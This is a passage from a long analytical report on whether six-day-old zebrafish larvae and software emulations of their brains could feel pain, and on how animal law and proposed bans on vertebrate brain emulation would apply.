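Larvae can also go still in response to a threat. *A cerebellar-prepontine circuit for tonic immobility triggered by an inescapable threat* (2022) reports that after intense vibration, larvae freeze, react less to sounds and sights, and are slow to turn upright when tipped over. An experiment that measures only how much a larva moves can't distinguish this response from giving up or from the effects of acid.

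Chen reports that the Fish Fire&Wire larva went through the test for futility-induced passivity before researchers mapped its brain, so modellers will be able to check whether their model stops swimming when the fish did. But if this is the ZAPBench fish, as seems likely, the microscope recorded its neurons and not its astroglia. Zanichelli and colleagues say that current models mostly leave out neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, and that the importance of glia remains poorly understood. A model with neurons alone might keep swimming long after the real larva would have stopped.

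### What would change the assessment

The most useful experiment would be a larval zebrafish version of the pygmy octopus experiment that Birch describes. The octopuses learned to avoid a chamber where they had received acid and to prefer one where they had received lidocaine to numb the injury. Birch thinks this is better evidence of feeling than a learned reflex, because the octopuses had changed how they valued the chambers. If simple conditioning fully explained their behavior, the sight of the acid chamber should have made them scrape their skin, as the acid did.

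Researchers could run this test in larvae without making the water acidic. Optovin, a drug that Ohnesorge and colleagues describe, activates a nociceptor channel only under ultraviolet light. An experimenter could shine the light on one part of a dish to cause irritation there, then see whether the larva learned to seek a painkiller elsewhere. Repeating the test without optovin would show how much of the avoidance came from the light itself. Making hungry larvae cross a warm area to reach food would test whether they weigh harm against reward. Positive results from several such experiments would justify moving larvae from investigation priorities to sentience candidates, even for someone who rejects the comparison with brain tissue.

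Other results would lower the probability that larvae feel anything. If larvae still avoided heat and gave up in the usual way after researchers disconnected the midbrain and forebrain from the hindbrain, those behaviours would be poor evidence of feeling. The connectome could also show that the midbrain pathways Merker considers essential are still largely unconnected at six days. That would be the strongest reason to treat larvae differently from adults, since the midbrain theories are the main basis for including adult fish.

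Whole-brain imaging could also help, but only with the right comparisons. Ohnesorge and colleagues recommend comparing the brain's response to harmful stimuli with its response to unpleasant but harmless ones, such as a tap on the dish or the alarm substance. Without these comparisons, brain activity that looks like pain might only be surprise.

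## Would an emulated fish feel what a fish feels?

Suppose that a six-day-old larva can feel pain. An emulation of its brain would feel pain too if two further things were true, so the argument has three premises:

1. The larva can feel.
2. Feeling depends only on how a brain is organised, meaning which parts affect which others and how. What the parts are made of doesn't matter.
3. The emulation copies enough of that organisation.

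The chance that all three are true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and it is usually much lower. Here is an example with invented numbers. Say there is a 40% chance that the larva can feel. If it can, there is a 50% chance that organisation is all that matters, and if so, a 30% chance that a particular model copies enough of it:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

A perfect copy would raise the result only to 0.2, because better engineering does nothing for the first two premises.

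It would be a mistake to estimate each premise separately and multiply, because they are linked. Suppose feeling is equally likely to require only the broad layout of a midbrain or to require very fine detail. If the broad layout is enough, say there is an 80% chance that the larva feels and an 80% chance that the model copies enough. If fine detail matters, say the chances are 20% and 10%. The second premise stays at 50% throughout. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.11, but working through the two cases gives:

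0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.165

The second answer is higher because if a theory requires little for a larva to feel, what it requires also tends to be easy for a model to copy.

If a premise is false, it doesn't follow that the emulation feels nothing. A bad copy might have experiences that no fish has.

### Sandberg's principle

Nobody knows how likely an emulated animal is to feel anything, so some philosophers have asked how people should treat one in the meantime. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His rule, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a researcher may not pinch an emulated mouse's tail for no reason if doing so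 to a real mouse would be forbidden.

Sandberg's main reason for caution is that the question may stay open for a long time. He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". He also thinks pinching the simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. This second reason would hold even if the emulation felt nothing, but it would apply equally to a mouse in a video game.

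The Ars Technica article *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* notes that people have only ever been flesh and blood. If nobody has encountered software that suffers, that may be because none has existed.

The precautions could take little effort. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, or leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. But Ars Technica points out that these measures would be enough only if pain were an animal's only source of suffering. A modeller could silence every nociceptor in an emulated larva and still leave the circuit that makes it give up when swimming fails, and the resulting state might be unpleasant too.

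The principle applies only when there is no evidence against it. Sandberg's example of such evidence is electrical activity in the emulation that looks nothing like the animal's. Before Minnick and colleagues adjusted their fly model, it would have done poorly on this test, because a smell activated far more neurons in one memory area than it does in a real fly.

This is a good test of whether a model is a faithful copy, but a poorer test of whether it feels anything. Sandberg says that activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was unconscious, though he finds that case more worrying. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes a related fear among philosophers who oppose building conscious machines, that engineering errors could cause suffering the engineers cannot detect.

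The principle also gives an emulation no more protection than the animal has. According to Birch, fish in British and European laboratories gain legal protection at five days old, so the principle would protect an emulation of the six-day-old Fish Fire&Wire larva but not one of a four-day-old.

### Birch on emulated brains

Birch became interested in artificial sentience because of OpenWorm, a project to emulate the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. In 2014 its developers connected an early version of the emulation to a Lego robot, with sonar in place of the worm's sense of touch and electric motors in place of its muscles. Nobody had programmed particular behaviours, but Birch reports that the robot stopped when something triggered its nose sensor and moved forward when its food sensor was active.

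Progress then slowed, partly because money was short and partly because a connectome leaves out so much. Birch told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if emulation had kept pace with mapping, people might already be looking at an "OpenDrosophila". He thought attempts to copy an insect's brain might be more likely to create sentience than the most intelligent AI systems. An emulated insect wouldn't beat ChatGPT on any benchmark, but it might reproduce more of the brain dynamics that matter for sentience.

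Groups have since connected fly-brain models to simulated bodies. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) argues that Eon Systems' demonstration moves digital suffering from philosophy to empirical measurement. This is only partly right, because measuring a model's activity cannot establish the second premise, that the same activity feels like something when a computer produces it. Researchers can measure whether the model's activity matches that of a suffering animal, which bears on the third premise.

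According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog summary of his book, Birch would give an emulation the same status as the animal. An emulated worm would be an investigation priority and an emulated fruit fly a sentience candidate. By the same reasoning, an emulated adult zebrafish would be a candidate, but an emulated larva only an investigation priority. Birch also worries about a "suffering explosion" if people treat such systems as things they can harm freely.

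Even if the animal and its software copy have equal status, Birch told 80,000 Hours that the animal is more likely to be sentient. The case for the animal's sentience depends on only the first of the three premises, while the case for the copy's depends on all three.

Birch thinks an emulation's behaviour would be better evidence of feeling than a chatbot's. Chatbots learn from human writing, including descriptions of pain, so they can produce convincing reports of feelings they may not have. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He gives the simpler example of a robotic patient at Imperial College London, which shows pained facial expressions when a trainee doctor presses too hard. Its designers programmed the expressions, so they are no evidence of pain. A neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal has no information about what people find convincing, so Birch would take its behaviour at face value.

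That seems right for a model built from measurements and only then tested. But a larval zebrafish model would have about 30 million connection strengths, most of them unmeasured. If modellers adjust those strengths until the virtual fish flees from heat as a real one does, that behaviour is no longer independent evidence. They would have to test the model on behaviour they hadn't used to fit it, such as learning to avoid the place where the heat was.

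### Would software be the wrong kind of thing?

Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument for the second premise. Neuroscientists generally think the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve those equations. Bancroft concludes that people have to consider that a simulated brain may be conscious.

This shows that a computer could in principle predict everything a larva's brain does, but not that it would feel what the larva feels. A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but one that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers. The dispute is largely about whether simulating a brain would produce feeling in the way that simulating a calculator produces addition.

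A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers supports the comparison with addition. If we replaced a larva's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, the fish would behave the same after each replacement, up to the last of its 100,000 or so neurons. If its feelings disappeared along the way, they would either vanish suddenly with one neuron or fade while the fish kept acting as though nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. But the argument works only if a device could do everything relevant that a neuron does, which critics of the second premise doubt.

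One such critic is the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who earlier argued against ruling out pain in fish. He thinks consciousness probably belongs to living systems. On his account, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like temperature and blood chemistry, and emotions are how an animal experiences that regulation. A larva dies when it runs out of energy, but if an emulated larva has a number labelled "energy", nothing happens when that number reaches zero unless a programmer has written a consequence.

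Seth also argues that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. When a neuron fires, it uses up fuel and alters its chemistry and structure, which affects how it fires next. There may therefore be no separate program to copy. A more detailed simulation wouldn't necessarily help, because simulating metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

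Eric Mandelbaum's narrower objection, as Chomanski summarises it, is that consciousness might depend on the way neurons constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and on the particular hardware that does this. If so, a copy that represented each neuron as a single unit would be far too coarse.

The evidence can't show that life is what matters, as these biological views claim, because every animal that people believe to be conscious is alive and also has neurons arranged in certain ways. An emulation would be the first system to have the arrangement without the life, but an emulated fish couldn't tell anyone whether it felt anything. Sandberg told Live Science that the useful information would come from a human emulation, because people could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. Even that answer might not persuade Seth, since an accurate copy of a person would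 say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything.

Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, the objection to an emulated fish having feelings is that it runs on a computer, not that it isn't alive. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. This power is measured by Φ (phi), which is zero for a system that splits into independent parts.

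Suppose two neurons in a larva excite each other. Each physically affects the other, so together they have a causal power that neither has alone. In an emulation, the loop exists in the program. The computer fetches one neuron's value from memory, calculates its effect, stores the result and moves on to the next. The physical connections between its transistors are the same as when it runs a spreadsheet. According to integrated information theory, an ordinary computer therefore has very little Φ as a whole, however faithful the emulation. The emulation could copy the larva's behaviour perfectly without having any of the larva's experience.

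Under the theory, the same model might feel if it ran on different hardware. Engineers can build neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons with physical circuits. If every model neuron had its own circuit, with physical connections like those in the fish, Φ could be high. Seth's view would still give reasons to doubt that the chip feels anything, because it isn't alive.

Integrated information theory is very controversial. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything close to a larva's brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows extremely fast with its size. The theory also implies that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepts that implication, but many researchers reject the theory because of it, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

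These objections make the second premise doubtful. But someone who was 70% confident that either Seth or Tononi was right could still give the premise up to a 30% chance of being true, which is too high to ignore.

### How much of the larva would a model copy?

Even people who accept that organisation is enough disagree about how finely a model has to copy it. Birch told 80,000 Hours that reproducing the general types of computation might suffice, or that a model might need every process down to those inside single neurons. These internal processes can matter. The worm steers towards a smell with the help of one neuron that combines two signals internally. One part of the neuron's output branch tracks the side-to-side movement of the head, and another tracks the strength of the smell. Birch concludes that a full emulation of the worm would have to model processes inside neurons. A minimal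 brain emulation, which needs only point neurons, could miss the way this neuron combines its signals.

Models that only forecast calcium traces fail the third premise on almost any view. Nothing in the video model trained on ZAPBench, for example, corresponds to one neuron exciting another. If researchers trained it on recordings of an injured larva, it might predict the activity that goes with pain, much as a weather forecast predicts rain. Such a network could in theory learn the brain's processes without anyone intending it. But when Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski tested forecasting programs on a simulated fish, the programs mostly relied on statistical shortcuts unless they had the fish's wiring diagram.

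A spiking model with the larva's measured wiring would be a much better candidate for feeling what a fish feels. But if it contained only neurons, it would lack the astroglia that make a larva stop swimming after repeated failures. A programmer could restore the behaviour with a simple counter of failed swims. If the general type of computation is enough for feeling, the counter might also restore whatever feeling goes with giving up. If the fine details matter, the model would also need the noradrenaline, ATP and adenosine that carry the signals in the fish.

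Birch's brainstem rule for lab-grown brain tissue offers a more specific test, because it can also be met by an artificial equivalent of a brainstem. He lists what the equivalent would have to do, and the table applies his list to a neuron-only emulation of the larva.

| Function of the brainstem | Would the emulation perform it? |
|---|---|
| Register the body's needs and decide which come first | Not unless someone supplies signals such as hunger |
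| Coordinate responses to those needs | Probably in part, through the midbrain circuits for hunting and escape |
| Regulate arousal | Doubtful without noradrenaline, hypocretin and similar substances |
| Support a cycle of sleep and waking | Unknown, and the two-hour ZAPBench recording is too short to show one |

The emulation would fall short, but modellers could fill most of these gaps with a simple virtual body and a few simulated chemicals. They would have good scientific reasons to add both, which would make the model behave more like a fish. But Birch wrote the rule for artificial devices that regulate living tissue, so applying it to a brain made entirely of software also requires the second premise.

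The lack of a body matters for pain in particular. Injury signals begin at nerve endings in the skin, so a model of the brain alone would receive one only if somebody supplied it by activating the nociceptors, as the Berkeley group supplied sugar signals to its fly model. A modeller who never did this would avoid the most obvious way of causing pain. That wouldn't rule out pain, because people can feel severe pain in an amputated limb, and a badly adjusted model might produce similar activity without any input.

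Leaving out the body could also cause suffering. A real larva normally sees the scene move when it tries to swim. In a bodiless emulation, the brain would send out swimming commands and nothing would change, which is how experimenters make larvae give up. If the model included the astroglia, and if giving up feels bad, the emulation could spend all its time in that state. Connecting it to a virtual body and scenery that respond to its swimming would prevent this.

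## Would a line at vertebrates stop emulation at fish, and what would it block?

No law appears to stop anyone from emulating a larval zebrafish, with or without a virtual body. Governments do regulate experiments on the living fish, and anyone drafting a vertebrate line for software would probably start from those rules. The rules differ on the age at which a larva becomes protected, which matters a lot for one version of the line.

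### Whom animal law protects

The European Union's main law on laboratory animals, Directive 2010/63, covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. The directive covers fish larvae once they feed independently. The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers the same two groups, and protects fish larvae once they can feed independently.

Neither law gives an age in days. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, considers that zebrafish don't start to feed independently before five days, so it treats a toxicity test on embryos up to 96 hours old as outside the Directive. The UK government's *Guidance on the use of Standard Genetically Altered Animal Protocols* (2022) also uses five days, for fish reared at 28°C. Laboratories whose fish start to feed at another age must give the details when they apply for a licence.

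Temperature matters because larvae develop more slowly in cooler water. A standard formula converts an age at 28.5°C into the equivalent age at another temperature, T:

hours at T = hours at 28.5°C / (0.055T − 0.57)

At 26°C, the usual limit of 120 hours becomes 120 / 0.86, or about 140 hours. At 25°C the limit is 149 hours, so by this formula a larva could be six days old (144 hours) and still have no protection.

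Independent feeding is a stand-in for the ability to feel pain. *Becoming Legal Animals*, an essay by a researcher who studies British zebrafish laboratories, traces the reasoning to an expert panel that advised the EU in 2005. The panel thought that pain evolved because it helps animals learn not to repeat mistakes. A larva that lives independently has to find food and avoid danger, so it can probably learn and may have the circuits for pain. Feeding is also a more practical test than the appearance of a brain structure. But a laboratory vet told the essay's author that a fish probably doesn't feel much different from one day to the next.

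EARA, an association that defends animal research, reports that the European Commission considered lowering the European age limit from 120 hours to 72. The change would have brought millions more larvae under the rules, but the Commission dropped the idea after EARA and the European Zebrafish Society disputed the science behind it.

A newer British law, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, covers vertebrates other than people, cephalopods, and decapods such as crabs and lobsters. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026), the Act doesn't specify a life stage, so its definition doesn't exclude a newly hatched fish. The Act set up the committee to help Parliament check whether ministers consider animal welfare when they make policy. It doesn't regulate laboratories, so researchers don't need a licence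 under it to experiment on larvae.

In the United States, the most relevant rule is a policy of the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy covers any live vertebrate in research that the service supports. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) explains how to apply it in its answers to common questions, *PHS Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2006). Larval fish count because they have vertebrae, but eggs do not count until they hatch. NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (2026) put hatching at about three days. *Hatching Fish* (2016) traces that limit to a 2009 report that compared zebrafish with chickens. Zebrafish researchers had traditionally used seven days.

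American rules cover zebrafish larvae from an early age but give young ones very little protection. NIH allows laboratories to kill larvae aged three to seven days with bleach, and says in its guidelines that the circuitry for feeling pain has not yet developed at seven days. Most of the papers it cites for this are about the forebrain or about how learning and social behaviour develop. This evidence is reasonable if pain requires a mature forebrain, but it doesn't address theories that place feeling in the midbrain.

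The US Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover fish. The text on govinfo, the government's online archive, defines "animal" as certain warm-blooded animals and excludes rats and mice bred for research. The *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act*, a bill in Congress, would add fish, reptiles, amphibians and cephalopods. Without such a change, neither American rule would apply to zebrafish experiments by a company that took no federal money.

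| Rule | Animals | When a zebrafish comes under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2010/63 | Vertebrates other than people, and cephalopods | When it feeds independently, at about 5 dpf |
| UK 1986 Act | Vertebrates other than people, and cephalopods | When it can feed independently, at about 5 dpf |
| UK 2022 Act | Vertebrates other than people, cephalopods and decapods | No age given |
| US Public Health Service policy | Vertebrates | At hatching, about 3 dpf |
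| US Animal Welfare Act | Some warm-blooded animals | Never |

### Why none of these laws reaches software

Each of these laws is about animals, and an emulation is not a live animal. The clearest example is the UK's 1986 Act, which defines a vertebrate as any animal of the sub-phylum Vertebrata, a branch of the evolutionary tree. Computer programs are not part of that tree. Ministers can extend the Act by order, but only to invertebrates, which it defines as animals outside that branch, so Parliament would have to pass a new law to cover software.

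The 1986 Act also treats an animal as alive until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. Researchers have to kill a larva and slice up its brain to map the synapses, so the fish has lost its protection by the time anyone can build an emulation from the map.

The laws do apply to the fish that supply the data. OLAW, for example, counts killing an animal for its tissue as a covered activity, so mapping a larva's brain needs approval if the Public Health Service pays for it. The EU Directive aims to replace animals in experiments where possible. A laboratory that tested a drug on an emulated fish could present the test as such a replacement, but a line at vertebrates might forbid it.

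### What people have proposed for artificial sentience

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He argues that there is no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He also wants a research programme on artificial suffering, whose results could end the ban early or extend it.

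Whether this ban would cover a fish emulation depends on what its makers intend and know. It would clearly cover a group that emulated a larva to find out whether the copy could feel. It would also cover a group that only wanted to understand swimming, if its members realised the model might be conscious. But someone who sincerely agreed with Key that fish feel nothing could deny knowingly taking that risk. The same applies to a fruit fly emulation.

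Metzinger thinks suffering also requires a conscious model of oneself, which a larva may lack. His ban would still apply, because it covers consciousness of any kind. He also notes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to create it. Emulating a fish to test whether emulations suffer would be an example of such research.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposed moratorium is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error. The paper describes his worry as an explosion of "human-like suffering", which is too narrow, since he allows that machines of fairly low intelligence might suffer intensely.

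Birch prefers a licensing scheme, in which companies would need a licence if they try to create artificial sentience candidates, or if their work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes openness about its work. Birch also thinks governments should plan regulation for systems that could plausibly exist soon, as well as those that already do. He counts adult fruit flies as sentience candidates, so a company would need a licence to emulate one, long before anyone emulated a fish. As worded, though, the scheme applies to companies, so a university laboratory might not need a licence.

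Birch suggests that a ban on one type of neural organoid, a lab-grown piece of human brain tissue, may be appropriate if that type becomes a sentience candidate. He opposes banning all organoid research. A similar approach to emulation might ban one type of fish model and allow others.

Other people would ban only artificial suffering and allow systems whose experiences are neutral or pleasant. To apply that rule to an emulated larva, a regulator would need to know what the emulation felt, and nobody can yet tell what even a real larva feels.

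The public may support something stronger. In a Sentience Institute survey, 69% of respondents said they would support a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs. But the question was about machines in general, and it's hard to know how many respondents would want the ban to cover a model of a fish a few millimetres long.

None of these proposals draws a line between vertebrates and invertebrates. The vertebrate line is therefore hypothetical, and its effects would depend on its wording.

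### Four ways to write the line

A drafter would first have to define a vertebrate brain model without relying on biological descent, since a program has none. The simplest definition would be a model that represents the brain of a vertebrate species. The line could then take at least four forms:

- Any-model rule: nobody may build or run a model of all or part of a vertebrate brain.
- Emulation rule: nobody may build or run a vertebrate brain model that meets the five requirements for a minimal brain emulation.
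- Protected-age rule: the emulation rule applies only if the model represents an animal old enough for animal law to protect it.
- Adult rule: the emulation rule applies only if the model represents an adult.

All four would allow emulations of worms and flies. They would also allow an artificial brain that copied no animal, even if its designers intended it to feel pain. Metzinger's ban would cover such a brain, and so would Birch's licences if a company built it.

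The table applies the four rules to existing and possible work. For the future models, it assumes that they meet all five requirements.

| Work | Any-model rule | Emulation rule | Protected-age rule | Adult rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and mapping live fish | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Activity forecasters, such as the video model | Blocks, if read literally | Allows | Allows | Allows |
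| Eye-movement circuit model | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| simZFish | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Whole-brain spiking model of a six-day-old larva, without a body | Blocks | Blocks | Usually blocks | Allows |
| The same model with a body | Blocks | Blocks | Usually blocks | Allows |
| Adult zebrafish emulation, about 10 million neurons | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Mouse emulation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, except early fetuses | Blocks adults only |
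| Human emulation | Blocks | Blocks | Allows, unless the drafter adds people | Blocks adults only |

### The surprising results

No version of the rule would protect living fish. Researchers could still film larvae, expose them to acid and heat, and slice up their brains, as long as they followed animal law. The Fish Fire&Wire team could finish its map, but under the first three rules nobody could use it to emulate the fish it came from. One reason for treating emulations differently is that animal experiments in many laboratories already go through ethical review, and emulations don't.

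The any-model rule would block a lot of work that has almost nothing to do with sentience. Few theories imply that the video model or the eye-movement circuit has feelings. The rule would even forbid the 36-unit models of the simulated fish.

The any-model rule would have its greatest effects outside fish research. Zanichelli and colleagues describe detailed models of mouse cortex and supercomputer simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, and the rule would forbid both. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, but the rule would also apply to researchers with no interest in emulation, such as someone modelling how a seizure spreads through a small piece of human cortex.

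The emulation rule, by contrast, would be too easy to avoid. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote the five requirements to help scientists classify models, so they had no reason to make them hard to evade. If a larva has 140,000 neurons, a model needs 126,000 to reach their 90% threshold, and a developer could stop at 125,000. Another could include every neuron but use firing rates instead of spikes, or give all neurons the same settings so that the model lacked varied cell types.

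None of these changes would make much difference to someone who thinks the broad organisation of the midbrain is enough for feeling. A drafter could lower the threshold to half of the neurons and drop the requirement for spikes, but each change would bring the rule closer to the any-model rule. Because researchers disagree about how many neurons a larva has, a developer could also cite whichever count put the model below the threshold.

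Giving the model a body makes no difference in any column, because none of the five requirements mentions one. But if the larval model feels anything, it might be worse off without a body, because its attempts to swim would always fail. The adult rule would allow the model with or without a body.

The protected-age rule would not cover emulations of human brains if it borrowed its ages from animal law. The EU and UK laws cover vertebrates other than humans, because separate rules protect human research participants. An emulation of a human brain may not count as a participant under those rules. The protected-age rule would therefore forbid emulating a mouse but allow emulating a person, unless its drafter explicitly added human brains.

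The adult rule has a similar gap. It would forbid emulating an adult mouse but allow emulating a newborn mouse or a human child. Hardly anyone would want that, so a workable adult rule would have to apply only to animals with a larval stage, such as fish and frogs.

All four versions ban emulating adult zebrafish, but this ban matters least for now because mapping an adult's brain would cost about $1 billion at the recent price of $100 per neuron. An adult's brain is also much harder to image than a larva's.

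### Where emulation would stop under each version

The any-model rule would make existing models of zebrafish circuits illegal, so it would stop work well before anyone emulated a fish. Research on flies could continue. Describing the rule as "stop at fish" would be misleading, because it would apply to models of any vertebrate at any scale.

The emulation rule comes closest to what the phrase suggests. Researchers could emulate the adult fruit fly but would then have to stop, because the next likely candidate is the larval zebrafish, which is a vertebrate. In practice, they could probably get very close to emulating a fish without breaking the rule.

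What the protected-age rule would block depends on which country's age limit it uses. The American limit of about three days would block emulation of almost every larva that neuroscientists study. The European limit of about five days would allow a laboratory to emulate a four-day-old, which can already swim and turn towards prey, so the emulation would not be trivial. Existing whole-brain maps come from fish between five and seven days old. The youngest of these is right at the European limit, and whether the rule covered it might depend on the temperature of the water it was raised in.

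Age is also an odd thing to regulate in a model. A minimal emulation needs no growth or plasticity, so a model of a four-day-old larva could run for ten years and still represent a four-day-old. If modellers added development, the model could pass the age limit while running, perhaps within minutes on a fast computer. The EU Directive already addresses a similar case in animals by covering a younger larva if experimenters will let it live into the protected stage and the procedure is likely to make it suffer then. A protected-age rule for software would need a comparable provision.

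The adult rule would allow emulation of the larval zebrafish. The first fish it blocked might instead be an adult *Danionella*, the tiny transparent fish that Janelia plans to study. Emulation would still stop at fish in a sense, but only after researchers had emulated a vertebrate that can hunt and learn. The rule would fit Birch's current ranking of adult and larval fish, but not if better experiments led to larvae being classed as sentience candidates.

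### Could a ban hold?

Animal law is fairly easy to enforce because animals are kept in places an inspector can visit. A zebrafish laboratory, for example, has tanks, staff and suppliers. An emulation of a larva would run on an ordinary gaming computer, and nobody could tell from outside whether the computer was running that or a legal emulation of a fly, which has about as many neurons. Even with access to the computer, an inspector would have to examine the emulated brain's wiring to work out which animal it came from.

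Limits on powerful chips wouldn't stop people from emulating fish brains, and might not do much to stop them from emulating even mouse brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse brain model needs 1–2 terabytes of memory, while a leading chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes. Four to seven such chips could hold the model, although moving data between them would slow it down.

A ban would have more effect at the data stage, where enforcing it wouldn't require searching private computers. Mapping a larva takes specialised microscopes and years of proofreading, and only a few groups can do it. Governments could make compliance a condition of research grants, much as the US Public Health Service does with its animal policy. Laboratories that hold connectomes already ask users to accept terms, and they could add a promise not to build an emulation. Journals could refuse to publish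 research that broke the ban.

These controls have gaps. Grant conditions don't bind a startup with private investors, and terms of use bind only the people who accept them. Countries disagree about rules for real larvae, so they are unlikely to agree quickly about virtual ones. A ban in one country could move the work to another, which is presumably part of why Metzinger asked for a global ban.

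The controls would also become much weaker after the data spread. A modeller needs only a list of the synapses, not the electron microscope images, and a cheap memory stick could hold dozens of copies of that list. No government could recall it once a few thousand people had downloaded it.

Hobbyists were making virtual fruit flies within a couple of years of the fly's connectome becoming public. Most of those flies were poor models, and a fish built from the wiring alone might be no better. The best models will probably come from laboratories with recordings of the same animal, which are also the groups most likely to obey a ban.

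Releasing a good working model would therefore matter more than releasing the wiring. After that, a hobbyist could run it without any skill in neuroscience. At the higher estimate of 4.2 gigabytes per larva, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold five copies. A thousand hobbyists with one such card each could run 5,000 emulated fish, and each extra copy would cost little more than the electricity.

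A ban imposed before a good model existed could probably delay its development by several years, because it would discourage universities and established companies, and progress would be slow without them. The Fish Fire&Wire embargo on papers ends in December 2027, so governments have about a year before the first results from that map can appear in print. A later ban would not prevent private use, but it might still stop companies from selling emulated fish or running millions of them in data centres, where the scale would make them easier to find.

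The any-model rule would be the easiest to check, since an inspector would only have to show that a program modelled a vertebrate's brain. But it would also outlaw harmless work by many scientists, who would have good reason to resist it. The emulation rule is better targeted, but a regulator would have to count neurons and inspect cell types to prove a violation, and developers could design their models to fall just short of the rule's threshold.

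Any ban could also discourage people from reporting problems. A group might build a model with 85% of a larva's neurons, believing it to be legal, and then notice activity that looks like lasting distress. If reporting it might lead to prosecution, the group would have a reason to delete the model and say nothing, and other groups might repeat the mistake. A regulator could reduce this risk by promising not to prosecute anyone who stopped the model and reported it promptly. Birch's licences would make such reports more likely, because the regulator would already know who was building what.

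## Is a line at vertebrates justified?

The case for drawing the line at vertebrates depends on whether that rule would prevent more suffering than other rules would, and on how much useful science it would stop. Problems with enforcement don't settle the question, because a rule can be worth having even if some people break it.

### The case for the line

A line at vertebrates is attractive mainly because people could apply it without first agreeing about consciousness. Everyone accepts that a zebrafish is a vertebrate and a fruit fly isn't. A rule covering every sentience candidate would need a panel to decide which animals qualify, and Birch admits that different expert panels could easily reach different views. Drafters of a vertebrate rule would only have to decide how complete a model must be before the rule applies.

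The line also resembles a boundary in animal law, so regulators could borrow existing definitions, but that boundary has moved. In the early 1990s a British advisory committee recommended protecting a single invertebrate species, the common octopus, which is one of about 300 octopus species. The EU protected all cephalopods in 2010. Its expert panel had also recommended protecting crabs, lobsters and their relatives, but the EU left these animals out after representatives of the bioscience sector objected to the paperwork. A rule that stopped at vertebrates would cover fewer animals than current British or European law, and it would allow people to emulate an octopus.

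Animal law also regulates experiments on vertebrates without forbidding them. A British researcher who wants to injure a live adult fish has to explain to an ethical review board why the benefits justify the harm, and may then be allowed to proceed. A ban on emulation would treat an emulated fish more strictly than a live one. Existing law is therefore a better precedent for requiring permission than for a ban.

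The best reason to be stricter with the emulation is that software is so easy to copy. The largest acid experiment on real larvae used 450 for each treatment. One graphics card running five emulated larvae at normal speed could repeat a ten-minute test 720 times a day, or more than 260,000 times a year. A modeller could also restore the fish to the moment before the injury and repeat the test, so it would never get used to the stimulus or die from it. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation, alter its mental state or secretly copy it.

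Birch compares the danger to industrial chicken farming. Governments could have banned fast-growing breeds fairly easily in the 1950s, before a huge industry depended on them. He prefers licences to a ban on artificial sentience, but at the end of his book he wonders whether never building such beings is the only way people can avoid treating them as tools.

These are good reasons to act early and to limit copying. They are weaker reasons to draw the line at vertebrates, because people can copy a virtual fly just as easily.

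### The fly and the fish

A line at vertebrates looks backwards by Birch's classification. It would allow people to emulate an adult fruit fly, which he counts as a sentience candidate, but not a larval zebrafish, which he counts only as an investigation priority. Brain size can't justify the difference, since the two have similar numbers of neurons.

Birch thinks the evidence for fruit flies and bees is already good enough to make them candidates for sentience. Some of it comes from judgement bias tests, in which experimenters teach an animal that one signal means a reward and another a punishment, then show it something in between. An animal in a bad mood should be less likely to respond to the ambiguous signal as if it meant a reward, and researchers have repeatedly found such biases in both insects. In 2022 another group taught fruit flies to connect something they saw with an event that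 came after a delay. Distracting the flies during the delay disrupted the learning, which suggests that they had to pay attention. Bumblebees will also choose a hotter surface to reach sweeter sugar water.

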